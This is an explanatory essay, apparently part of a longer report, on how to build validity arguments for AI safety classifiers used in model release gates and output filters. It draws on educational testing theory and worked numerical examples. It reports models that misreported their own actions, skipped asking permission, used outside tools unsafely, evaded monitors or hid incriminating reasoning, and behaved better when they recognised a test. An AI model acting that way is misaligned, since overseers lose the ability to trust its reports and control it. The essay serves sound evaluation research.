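# Validity arguments for automated safety classifiers in release and filtering decisions

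## Safety classifiers, release gates and test validity

AI developers use safety classifiers, also called judges, to check their models. These are AI models that read another model's output and label it safe or unsafe, or score how harmful it is. Developers combine these labels to help decide whether to release a new model, and use single labels to decide whether to block a response, refuse a request or drop a document from a training set. Each decision rests on several assumptions: that the label reflects the harm the developer's policy describes, that other prompts or another run would have given much the same result, that behavior in a test resembles behavior in use, and that the score justifies the decision. Specialists in educational testing, a field that has long used scores to make decisions about people, have a method for writing down such assumptions and checking them one by one.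 They call the result a validity argument.

### Judges and their verdicts

Developers build judges in two ways. A fine-tuned classifier is a model, often a small one, that the developer has trained further on labeled examples. The policy ends up in the model's weights, so changing it usually means training the model again. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that receives the policy as written instructions along with the material to be judged. Changing the policy then requires only a text edit, but a careless edit can change the labels it assigns.

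The classifier's input is at least one response. It usually includes the request too, because an instruction to seal a container and wait can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. For agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools), the input can be the whole record of the work, including the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, describes monitoring this whole record when the company uses agents internally.

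The judge returns a verdict, which is its label for one item. Many judges first produce a number, and a threshold turns the number into a label. Some add a category of harm or a written reason. A "positive" verdict here always means "judged harmful", so a false positive is a harmless output that the judge flagged. Some papers use "positive" to mean "judged harmless".

Developers use automated judges instead of people mainly because there is too much for people to read. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on more than 54,000 simulated tasks from Codex, its coding agent. At five minutes a task, one person would need 4,500 hours, or more than two working years, to read one model's records. Responses also have to be blocked before the user sees them, and no human staff could do that for a popular chatbot.

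Release schedules also encourage automated evaluation. A news report from April 2025, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, quoted the company on "a growing suite of automated evaluations" that could keep up with faster releases, though OpenAI still used human testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had considerably shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who then led the company's preparedness work, credited automation with "a good balance". Some automated evaluations, such as multiple-choice tests of biology knowledge, need only an answer key. Judges are used when the answer is free text or a series of actions, as it is for most questions about harmful behavior.

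### Gates and filters

A release gate is a rule that a model ships only if its score on a test set meets a pass mark. To measure the model, the developer runs it on, say, 1,000 test prompts, has a judge label every response, and calculates the share flagged, which no single label changes much.

A filter is a rule that blocks or removes individual items based on the judge's verdict on each one. Each verdict covers a single response, request or training document and is not averaged with others. If the judge is wrong, a particular user gets a dangerous answer or a harmless question goes unanswered.

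OpenAI runs something like both on the same models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). As part of this review, OpenAI tests a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing before employees may use it outside its isolated research environment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Some tests probe for a specific failure, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay records of real Codex work and measure how the new model tends to behave.

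At the same stage, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI uses classifiers to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, configured as they are for outside users. These classifiers are filters, as is Auto-Review, which checks Codex's potentially dangerous actions and hands them back to the employee. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety evaluations and automated attacks on the model's defenses, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

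It is harder to tell whether the review is strictly a gate. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 of a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use, and "blocking" suggests that a model which fails goes no further. But people make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group uses written reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards to judge the remaining risk. In such a process, a judge's score may be decisive or only a small part of the evidence.

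In late September 2026, such a review led OpenAI to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report that drew on an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did poorly on alignment tests. It was worse than its predecessor at being honest about which actions it had and had not taken, and at asking permission before continuing with tasks. At times it turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI publicly confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In November, EconoTimes reported that the company counted it among models it had held back because it needed more time to reach its safety standards.

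Much less is public about the part that automated scores played. Jain spoke of tests and of higher levels of deception, which suggests counts or rates, and with tests of this size a judge very likely produced some of them. But Zeff also describes safety concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. A numerical pass mark could have decided the outcome, researchers could have read the transcripts and objected, or they could have used the scores to choose which transcripts to read. The case shows that safety test results can stop a launch, but it isn't evidence that a judge's score was the deciding factor here.

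Incidents in actual use, not just test scores, can lead a developer to halt a model. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after such incidents, and had then built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.

### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose people and a judge have both labeled the same 1,000 outputs as harmful or harmless. The figures below are invented, and for now the human labels count as correct.

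| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Judge: passed | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of harmful outputs in the material, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes, here 912 of 950, or 96%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, here 40 of 78, or 51%.

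Judge and people agree on 952 of the 1,000 outputs. That sounds excellent until one notices that a judge which passed everything, without reading a word, would agree with people on 950. Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

People label 5% of outputs harmful and the judge flags 7.8%, so they would agree by chance on (0.05 × 0.078) + (0.95 × 0.922) = 0.880 of outputs. Their observed agreement is 0.952, which gives a kappa of (0.952 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880) = 0.60. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

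Precision and kappa both depend heavily on prevalence, and test sets tend to contain a far higher proportion of harmful material than ordinary traffic does. On material in which only 5 in 1,000 outputs are harmful, the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, flags 4 of those 5 and about 40 harmless outputs. Precision drops from 51% to 9%. Raw agreement with people rises slightly to 96%, while kappa falls to 0.16. Readers therefore learn little from precision or kappa if the developer doesn't also report the prevalence.

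The same arithmetic explains how a judge can suit a gate and fail as a filter. Imagine a judge that flags 25 of the 50 harmful outputs in the table and, by mistake, 25 of the 950 harmless ones. It reports a harmful rate of 5%, which is exactly right, because the two kinds of error cancel. As a filter it would let half of the harmful outputs through. (Even for the gate its accuracy is partly luck. Given a model with a true rate of 10%, this judge would report about 7.4%. It would still rank the two models correctly.)

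A judge with 98% sensitivity and 96% specificity might work well as a filter against help with biological weapons. It catches nearly all harmful outputs, though it also blocks one harmless output in 25. But suppose the same judge is used to compare two models, one that produces 1 harmful output per 1,000 and another that produces 2. It flags about 41 outputs per 1,000 from the first model and 42 from the second. The scores are almost the same, even though the second model produces harmful outputs twice as often, because nearly all the flags are false. A release gate that depended on this comparison would be close to useless.

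Gates are also vulnerable to judge errors that differ between models. If a new model writes longer answers, and the judge wrongly flags 6% of its harmless outputs compared with 4% of the old model's, the new model's score gets worse by almost two percentage points with no change in harm. In a filter, this would modestly increase the number of wrongly blocked answers, but at a gate it could decide the release, because the pass mark may be only a point or two away.

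### What "valid" means

Testing specialists would not call the judge in the table valid or invalid. In their usage, validity belongs to an interpretation of scores and to a use of them, not to the instrument itself. An arithmetic exam may support the conclusion that a child can add fractions without supporting the conclusion that the child will make a good accountant. Validity also differs from reliability, which is consistency, so a judge that returns the same wrong verdict every time is still perfectly reliable.

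When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated Codex tasks. It cited this result and a new suite of alignment tests as grounds for calling Astra "better aligned". That claim needs much more support than the flag comparison, which requires little more than correct counting. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, objected to this inference: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that."

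The commentary goes too far in holding that one can never conclude from fewer flags that bad behavior is less common. Testing programs often draw conclusions of that kind, and some have the evidence to support them. But OpenAI's own overview gives a specific reason for care here. It reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. If the judge that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the fall could reflect lower sensitivity on Astra's outputs. A judge that catches half as large a share of the bad behavior will raise half as many true flags even if the behavior is equally common. OpenAI stresses that its evasion findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade, and its other alignment tests also favored Astra, so this is only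 a possibility to rule out. Doing so would require measuring the judge's sensitivity on each model separately.

The idea that validity belongs to interpretations took decades to settle. Before the Second World War, testers mostly checked a test by correlating its scores with an outcome such as later grades. In 1954 the American professional associations published recommendations, prepared under the psychologist Lee Cronbach, that divided validity into four kinds. Content validity meant that the questions covered the subject. Predictive and concurrent validity meant that scores matched an outside measure, taken later or at the same time. Construct validity meant that the test measured the underlying quality, or construct, it was supposed to measure. Cronbach and Paul Meehl soon combined predictive and concurrent validity into criterion validity, which left three kinds.

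Treating validity as several separate types encourages testers to establish one and stop. A developer does something similar by calling a judge validated because it agrees with human labels. That agreement is useful criterion evidence, but it doesn't show whether the test prompts cover the harms in the policy or whether the judge and the human labelers make the same mistake.

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 and again in 1995 that validity is a single judgment of how well evidence and theory support the meaning given to a score and the action taken on it. Content coverage and correlations with outside measures became kinds of evidence for that judgment. Messick also named two ways for a score to go wrong. A test can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure, as a safety test does if it has no prompts about fraud. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the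 construct, which Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. An example is the longer answers above, which drew more false flags. The American testing standards of 1999 largely adopted Messick's view and list five sources of evidence: test content, the process that produces responses (or scores), the internal structure of the test, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

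A unified theory is demanding, and it gave practitioners little help in deciding where to begin or when they had done enough. Michael Kane's argument-based approach, developed from the 1990s onward, gives them a procedure. The tester first writes out every inference that leads from the observed performance to the decision, with its assumptions, and then gathers evidence on each, starting with the doubtful ones. Ambitious interpretations need more inferences and so more evidence. Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a judge's perfect agreement with human labels on a test set is no evidence that the test set resembles real use.

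Developers have started to use related ideas. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) devotes a section to "external validity", meaning whether test results hold outside the test, and to models' awareness that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable, of the sort that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". Wherever a safety case cites a judge's score as evidence, it needs to include a validity argument for that score.

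## The four inferences from a verdict to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, names the two stages of the method. The first is the *interpretation/use argument*, which sets out the inferences from the scores to the action taken on them. The second is the *validity argument*, an evaluation of whether that reasoning is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. (People often use "validity argument" for both stages together.) The order matters because a developer who begins with the evidence tends to claim whatever the evidence happens to cover. For example, a company with many human labels might build its argument around those labels.

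Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this into four steps for machine-learning benchmarks. The researcher defines the inference, specifies conditions under which it holds, collects evidence for and against those conditions, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports. They apply these steps to ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to measure progress. When other researchers built a new test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore give up the claim that an ImageNet error rate gives a model's error rate on other images, but keep the claim that a model which ranks higher on ImageNet tends to rank higher elsewhere. A developer who compares a harmful rate with a fixed pass mark is making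 the kind of claim they gave up.

### Claim, warrant, backing and rebuttal

Kane's vocabulary for a single inference comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that most good arguments don't look like proofs. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Toulmin's best-known example, which concerns a man called Harry. The *claim* is the conclusion to be defended, that Harry is a British subject. The *datum* is the fact offered in support, that Harry was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects the two, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. The *backing* is what shows that the rule holds, here the nationality statutes. A *rebuttal* is a circumstance in which the rule doesn't apply, for example that Harry's parents might have been aliens or that he might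 have become an American. Because of such exceptions, the claim carries a *qualifier*, "presumably".

For a safety judge, the datum might be that it flagged a certain response, and the claim might be that the response breaks the developer's policy on weapons. The warrant is that responses this judge flags generally break the policy. A comparison of the judge's flags with experts' labels would be backing. One rebuttal is that the response repeated the dangerous request only to refuse it. If only 51% of the judge's flags are correct, "presumably" is too strong a qualifier.

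Toulmin also noticed that facts can be relevant in different ways. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not aliens only removes one reason to doubt that presumption. Likewise, an experiment showing that a judge's verdicts don't depend on response length removes one reason to doubt them. It doesn't show that the judge can detect harm, since random verdicts wouldn't depend on length either.

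Rules that look alike can need different kinds of backing. Zoological classification backs the rule that a whale will be a mammal, statutes back the rule that a Bermudan will be a Briton, and statistics back the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The inferences behind a release decision also need different kinds of backing. Expert labels can back a rule about what a flag means, but not one about how much harm is acceptable, however many labels there are.

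### Two models and a pass mark

Suppose a developer will ship a model only if no more than 1.5% of its outputs on a set of test prompts are harmful. A judge flags 1.2% of the current model's outputs as harmful and 0.9% of the intended replacement's. (The figures are invented.) The developer concludes that the new model is safer and may ship.

That sentence contains two conclusions, and neither follows from the other. "Safer" compares the two models, so it would still hold if the judge had inflated both rates by the same amount. "May ship" compares one model's rate with a fixed number, so any inflation of that rate directly affects the comparison. The old model also passes, so passing does not show that the new model is safer. A replacement with a harmful rate of 1.7% would be safer than an old model with a rate of 2%, but it would still fail. The rule also concerns *harmful* outputs, while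 the judge gives the percentage of *flagged* outputs. These percentages are equal only if the judge makes no errors or its errors happen to cancel.

### From the output to the decision

Arguments in Kane's style usually contain four inferences, called scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision, and all four also apply to safety judges. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who assess trainees in simulations, pairs each inference with typical evidence, such as rater training for scoring and the sampling plan for generalization.

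The scoring inference is that the judge's verdict on an output reflects the harm the policy defines. It can fail if the policy is so vague that two careful experts would label the same output differently. It can also fail because the judge isn't given the user's request, or because its verdict depends on alarming words rather than on what the output would enable someone to do.

There is less evidence for this inference than the popularity of judges suggests. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), most research on language models as judges has checked face validity (whether the verdicts look sensible) and convergent validity (whether they agree with another measure of the same quality). Researchers have also run judges repeatedly to see whether their verdicts change, but they have paid much less attention to whether a judge measures the intended construct. Face validity is especially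 weak evidence here because language models produce coherent, plausible text even when they are wrong.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had assembled the answers piece by piece and so knew the correct marks. The judge got 4.72% of its marks wrong, almost always by being too lenient. It credited 10.4% of the points that answers lacked and denied only 0.1% of the points they contained. A pass mark applied to the judge's scores therefore lets through more answers than the same pass mark applied to the correct scores. A similarly lenient safety judge would make every model look safer than it is.

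The generalization inference goes from the verdicts obtained to those the developer would expect over all comparable prompts, runs, judges and wordings of the judge's instructions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for the sampling part: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. The last condition is the easiest to meet. If the developer trained the new model on the same prompts the old one failed on, its 0.9% may describe little beyond those prompts. Nor can the developer draw at random from all harmful requests, because nobody has a list of them. It has to name the population it means (for example, "requests like those in last month's traffic") and accept that the result applies only to that population.

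A filter needs a different sort of consistency, because someone who wants a forbidden answer can rephrase the request and try again. If a judge catches 98% of harmful outputs and its misses on different rephrasings are independent (an unrealistic assumption), the chance that at least one harmful answer gets through in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. At a gate, the same random misses would average out to a small and fairly predictable undercount of harmful outputs.

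The extrapolation inference runs from performance in the test to behavior and harm in actual use. For a gate, this inference usually goes furthest beyond the evidence. The test prompts have to resemble what people will ask, and the model has to behave with users as it did with testers, even though it may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). A filter already works on real material, so its developer doesn't have to predict what the model will do. But developers often measure a filter's error rates on a prepared set of examples, and those rates have to hold for ordinary traffic and against people trying to get around the filter. Training-data filters have a further gap, because even if the filter correctly removes every document that contains a dangerous method, the trained model may still piece the method together from the remaining documents.

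The decision inference goes from the interpreted score to a decision to release, withhold or block. Freiesleben and Zezulka require a decision rule to reflect the benefits and drawbacks, to be fair across subgroups and to have no harmful effects on the wider system. Measurement can inform these judgments but not settle them. If the new model produces fewer insults but more usable advice on growing pathogens, its rate of harmful outputs falls while the danger rises. If people use it twice as much as the old model, it may do more total harm even at a lower rate.

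| Inference and use | Warrant | Assumptions | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, gate | The share of outputs the judge flags tracks the share that break the policy, equally well for both models | Experts can apply the policy consistently; the judge sees the full context; its error rates are the same for both models | Expert labels on flagged and passed outputs from each model | The judge misses more of the new model's harmful outputs than of the old one's |
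| Scoring, filter | An item the judge flags breaks the policy, and an item it passes does not | The judge is right about single items, including unusual ones; its threshold suits the harm | Sensitivity and specificity for each kind of harm; edits that change only the harm | The judge flags refusals, or passes harmful answers in some languages |
| Generalization, gate | Another sample of comparable prompts and another run would give nearly the same rates | The prompts are a fair and sufficient sample; neither model trained on them; the judge's exact instructions matter little | Fresh prompts, repeated runs, reworded instructions, a second judge | The models change places when the developer rewords the judge's instructions |
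| Generalization, filter | The judge would give the same item, or a close paraphrase, the same verdict again | Verdicts don't depend on chance or phrasing | Repeated verdicts on identical items and on paraphrases | Sending a blocked request a few more times produces an answer |
| Extrapolation, gate | A model with fewer harmful outputs in the test does less harm in use | The test covers the harms that occur in use; the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test | Replays of real conversations; monitoring and incident reports from earlier releases | The new model behaves better only when it recognizes a test |
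| Extrapolation, filter | The judge's error rates hold on live material, and blocking prevents harm | Live material resembles the test set; attackers don't find a way around; the content is hard to get elsewhere | Human review of random live items, including passed ones; attacks by outside testers | Users discover a phrasing that the judge always passes |
| Decision, gate | A model below the pass mark may ship | 1.5% reflects the cost of shipping a harmful model and of withholding a good one; no serious risk lies outside the score | Analysis of consequences; results of earlier releases close to the pass mark | The average falls while the most dangerous category rises |
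| Decision, filter | The system should block whatever the judge flags | The harm prevented outweighs the useful answers lost; the losses don't fall mainly on one group | The cost of both kinds of error at the true prevalence; complaints and appeals | Most blocked requests about overdoses come from nurses |

The arguments also differ because a developer can learn more about a filter than about a gate once it is in use. A filter yields new evidence every day if someone reviews a sample of the items it passed. Reviewers who see only flagged items can calculate precision, but they can't find out what the judge missed. A gate makes perhaps a handful of decisions a year, which is far too few to estimate its error rate. The developer also never sees how a model it withheld would have behaved in public. It therefore has to make most of the case for a gate in advance.

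### What must be true before the new model ships

For "the new model is safer and may ship" to follow from the figures of 1.2%, 0.9% and 1.5%, all of these have to hold, at least approximately:

- The policy defines harm clearly enough that qualified people would mostly agree on which outputs break it.
- The judge had the information it needed, including the user's request and, for an agent, the actions taken.
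- Its flags follow the policy and not some other feature of the text, such as length, tone or the presence of a warning.
- It misses the same share of harmful outputs from both models and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, or else the developer has measured the difference and allowed for it.
- The developer has converted the flagged rate into an estimate of the harmful rate, which is what the pass mark limits.
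- Both models answered the same prompts, with the same settings, tools and safeguards.
- Neither model had trained on those prompts, and the developer had not trained the new one to satisfy this particular judge.
- The prompts are a fair sample of some stated population, and numerous enough that a fresh sample would very probably leave the new model below both the old one and the pass mark.
- Another run, another reasonable wording of the judge's instructions or another competent judge would lead to the same result.
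- The prompts cover the harms that matter, in sensible proportions.
- The new model treats users as it treated testers.
- The version that ships is the version in the test.
- The harmful outputs that remain are no more severe than the old model's.
- People won't use the new model so much more, or for so much riskier work, that total harm increases.
- Someone has a good reason for setting the limit at 1.5%.
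- Nothing outside the score, such as a tester's report or an incident during internal use, is reason enough to hold the model back.

Some of these items are easy to check, such as whether both models ran with the same settings, which can be confirmed from logs. Others take months of work, and a few require a forecast, such as how people will use a model that isn't out yet. A developer can shorten the list by claiming only that the judge flagged the new model less often on these prompts, but that claim doesn't justify a release.

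### Why strong evidence doesn't make up for a broken inference

Each inference starts from the conclusion of the one before, so extra evidence for one can't make up for a lack of evidence for another. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) quotes a passage in which Kane compares the argument to a chain and its weakest link. Freiesleben and Zezulka use Kane's other image, a bridge that a single failed span can make useless.

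*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a paper from outside safety, builds a price index for AI services on a scale of model capability derived from benchmark scores, then audits the scale using Kane's four inferences. The scale passed on extrapolation, since capability rose with release date across 757 models (a rank correlation of 0.88) and also tracked two outside criteria. It failed on scoring because six of the nine anchoring benchmarks that the audit could test worked differently for models from different release years. Removing the suspect benchmarks preserved the order of the models but changed the distances between them, which the price index depends on. The good outside correlations couldn't correct this problem. A release gate is in a similar position, since whether a model meets a fixed pass mark depends on the size of its harmful rate, not just on whether that rate is lower than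 another model's.

Evidence for one inference can also be mistaken for evidence for another. Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the items on a test rank those who take it, and got 0.5223 from the judge's marks and 0.5231 from the correct marks, which contain no judging errors. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the answers and checklists, not the judge's reliability. In simulations, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality, while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%. Another statistic, the dependability index, is easily mistaken for the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. It was between 0.52 and 0.74 for a judge whose decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, and would have been between 0.54 and 0.68 for a judge that made no errors. Zhu recommends using correct labels, or varying the judge's instructions,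 whenever the question is about the judge.

Reynolds points out that individually sound studies may leave gaps between them, a problem that Kane's bridge image tends to hide. In one of Reynolds's hypothetical cases, a model answers 90% of legal test questions correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. Both results are true, but the tool overlooks a decisive precedent in a fifth of requests, which makes a fifth of the final memos defective. Neither study measured omissions. The case is realistic. Vendors had advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they were built, but a preregistered evaluation later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

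To catch such gaps, Reynolds compares adjoining studies by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. This check is easy to run for a gate, but a gate can easily fail it. For example, the developer may have compared the judge with experts in March, on chatbot answers and with an older version of the judge's instructions, then used it in September on the records of coding agents.

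Studies can match on every one of these points and still combine badly. Reynolds imagines reviewers who catch 90% of defects on average, but far fewer of those made by the best systems, whose mistakes are subtler. Applied to the release gate, the condition for combining a study of the judge with a test of the models looks like this:

P(flag | model) = P(flag | harmful, model) × P(harmful | model) + P(flag | harmless, model) × P(harmless | model)

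A developer often has only one estimate of the judge's sensitivity, from a study that pooled the outputs of several models. That estimate is P(flag | harmful), which is not conditioned on the model. Using it in the equation is valid only if, given whether an output is harmful, the chance of a flag does not depend on which model wrote it. If the new model's harmful answers are politer and harder to spot, the pooled estimate is too high for that model, which will look safer than it is.

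A release test can also mislead if the developer runs its filter during the test and uses the same judge for both. The filter removes nearly everything the judge would flag, so the score will be close to 0% however many harmful outputs the judge misses.

A developer can sometimes avoid relying on a weak inference instead of strengthening it, which Reynolds calls replacement. For example, a law firm that measures defects in its own finished memos can defend its use of a tool without first proving that the underlying model is good at legal reasoning. A developer could similarly release a model to a small group and have people review a random sample of real conversations. It would then depend much less on its test prompts, although it would still have to argue that the results from the small group apply to everyone else.

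### Objections to the method

The psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks testers have made validity far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the mercury rise. A judge meets it if harmfulness is a real property of outputs and differences in harmfulness cause the differences in verdicts. Their objection has force because people can build a validity argument from correlations without investigating what produces them. For example, a judge may agree with experts on a test set simply because the harmful answers in it are longer.

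Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the accounts are complementary. Borsboom and colleagues say what it is for an instrument to measure something, and Kane says how to find out what can be concluded from its scores. That seems right for safety judges, and in practice this means including the causal condition among the assumptions of the scoring inference, where controlled edits can test it. The condition can't replace the other inferences, since it concerns only the judge and not the prompts or the pass mark. It is also unclear whether policy-violating harmfulness "exists" in the way that temperature does, since a company can change it by rewriting a paragraph of its policy. Narrower properties fit the condition better. For example, whether an answer contains working steps for making a nerve agent is a fact about the answer, and it can cause a verdict.

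Another critic, Cizek, accepts that validity concerns interpretations but wants to exclude uses from it. *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* separates what scores mean from whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Strong evidence that a biology exam matches the curriculum doesn't show that schools should require it for a diploma, and evidence that the requirement keeps students in school doesn't show that the exam measures biology. Messick described a single overall judgment that combines both kinds of evidence, but Cizek maintains that such a judgment is impossible and that nobody has ever produced one. In Cizek's view, establishing what scores mean comes first and is necessary but not sufficient to justify using them. To defend the use, Cizek would borrow from program evaluation, which has established methods for identifying who is affected and weighing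 costs against benefits.

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the American testing standards' definition of validity, which concerns the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses" and so treats meaning and use as one idea. Judges illustrate Shepard's position well. Whether 80% sensitivity is adequate depends on whether the judge will compare two models or screen requests about pathogens, so the use determines what evidence about meaning the developer should collect. Cizek's separation is still valuable, because the people who interpret the 0.9% shouldn't be under pressure to make it support a launch date. Kane's scheme can accommodate both points, because it begins with the intended use and still keeps the decision as a separate inference, and much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "valid".

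The worry I'd expect from anyone who has read a corporate safety report is harder to answer.

The developer writes its own validity argument, so it can choose claims it already knows how to support. It might thoroughly prove that its judge agrees with human labelers and leave readers to assume the rest of the argument.

Kane's requirement that the argument be complete as well as plausible partly answers this objection. A company that ships a model because of a score is claiming that the score justifies shipping, even if it never wrote that down. It may retreat to a more modest claim, but then the score no longer supports the release. Developers can also commit themselves before they run the test by publishing the inferences and the findings that would defeat them. *The Price of Intelligence* preregistered its audit and reported that its own scale had failed the scoring inference.

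The same audit shows how much freedom an author has in deciding whether an inference passes. Its decision inference passed even though uncertainty about capability shrank toward the strongest models, the opposite of what had been predicted. Smaller uncertainty is good for a price index, so the pass is defensible, but a less scrupulous author could use that freedom to pass almost anything. There is also no rule for deciding when the list of assumptions is complete. Outsiders with an interest in finding missing assumptions are probably the best protection against omissions.

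### Safety cases

Engineering has a similar tradition, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, traces it to safety-critical industries. A safety case makes a claim about one context of deployment, just as validity belongs to one use of a score. As in Kane's method, the writer states a claim, breaks it into parts and attaches evidence to each. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence a defeater, which is close to Toulmin's rebuttal.

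The main difference is that a safety case concerns a system, while a validity argument concerns a score. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a safety case should cover the whole system. In the two-model example, it would also have to deal with stolen model weights, failed safeguards and the company's ability to withdraw the model, none of which the 0.9% measures. The validity argument supports the part of the safety case that cites that figure as evidence.

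In both traditions, it is hard to determine how confident the reader should be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It finds that confidence is difficult to quantify, although trying to do so can improve the case, and it proposes a way for developers to prioritize defeaters for investigation. It also proposes using a panel made up entirely of language models to estimate confidence in the lowest-level claims through a Delphi exercise, in which panelists give estimates over several rounds. Those models would also be judges, so their estimates would need their own validity argument.

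Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), from the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary, come closest to connecting the traditions in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*. They built a demonstration in which one AI agent assesses a patient's risks before surgery, other agents make the same assessment in the role of specialists such as a cardiologist, and a judge scores how well the first assessment agrees with theirs. They asked what such a score could contribute to a safety argument, and reported no error rates.

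The judge's score is a weighted sum. Coverage of the specialist's risks and treatment of critical items count for 30% each, correctness and specificity together for 20%, and the ordering of risks and the recommended actions for 10% each. A weighted sum allows the compensation that Kane rules out. An assessment that misses one critical item can score at most 0.4 on that part, but with perfect marks on everything else it would still total 82 out of 100, a "medium" grade. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap the total at 69 when an assessment misses a major critical item, and they send the case to a human reviewer.

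The cap works only if one of the agents has noticed the problem. Clegg and colleagues give the example of a patient who once received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen for years. If the anesthetist agent and the specialist agents all overlook it in the records, the judge still reports a high score, because the score measures whether the assessments agree and not whether they are complete.

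Clegg and colleagues also distrust the judge's explanation of its scores. The explanation defined coverage as the number of matched risks divided by the total, but the judge's instructions described coverage only loosely, and nothing guaranteed that it did the division. Other instructions told it to "penalise" inaccuracies without specifying by how much. They conclude that judges in critical settings need explicit formulas, traceable evidence and calculations shown to run the same way each time. That would make the scores reproducible and much easier to audit. But if every agent had overlooked the bleomycin, the patient's assessment would still get the same high score on every run.

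## How educational testing programs validate machine scoring

Educational testing is the closest mature practice to safety judging. In the 1990s the organization that registers American architects added a design section to its licensing exam and scored it by computer (Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo, 2025, *Technology-Based Assessment*). Software now also helps score essays and spoken answers in admissions tests and state school tests. The American medical licensing exam includes 13 simulated patient cases that change with the candidate's actions, and software grades how the candidate managed each case as well as the final diagnosis. Grading these cases is quite similar to judging the record of an agent's work.

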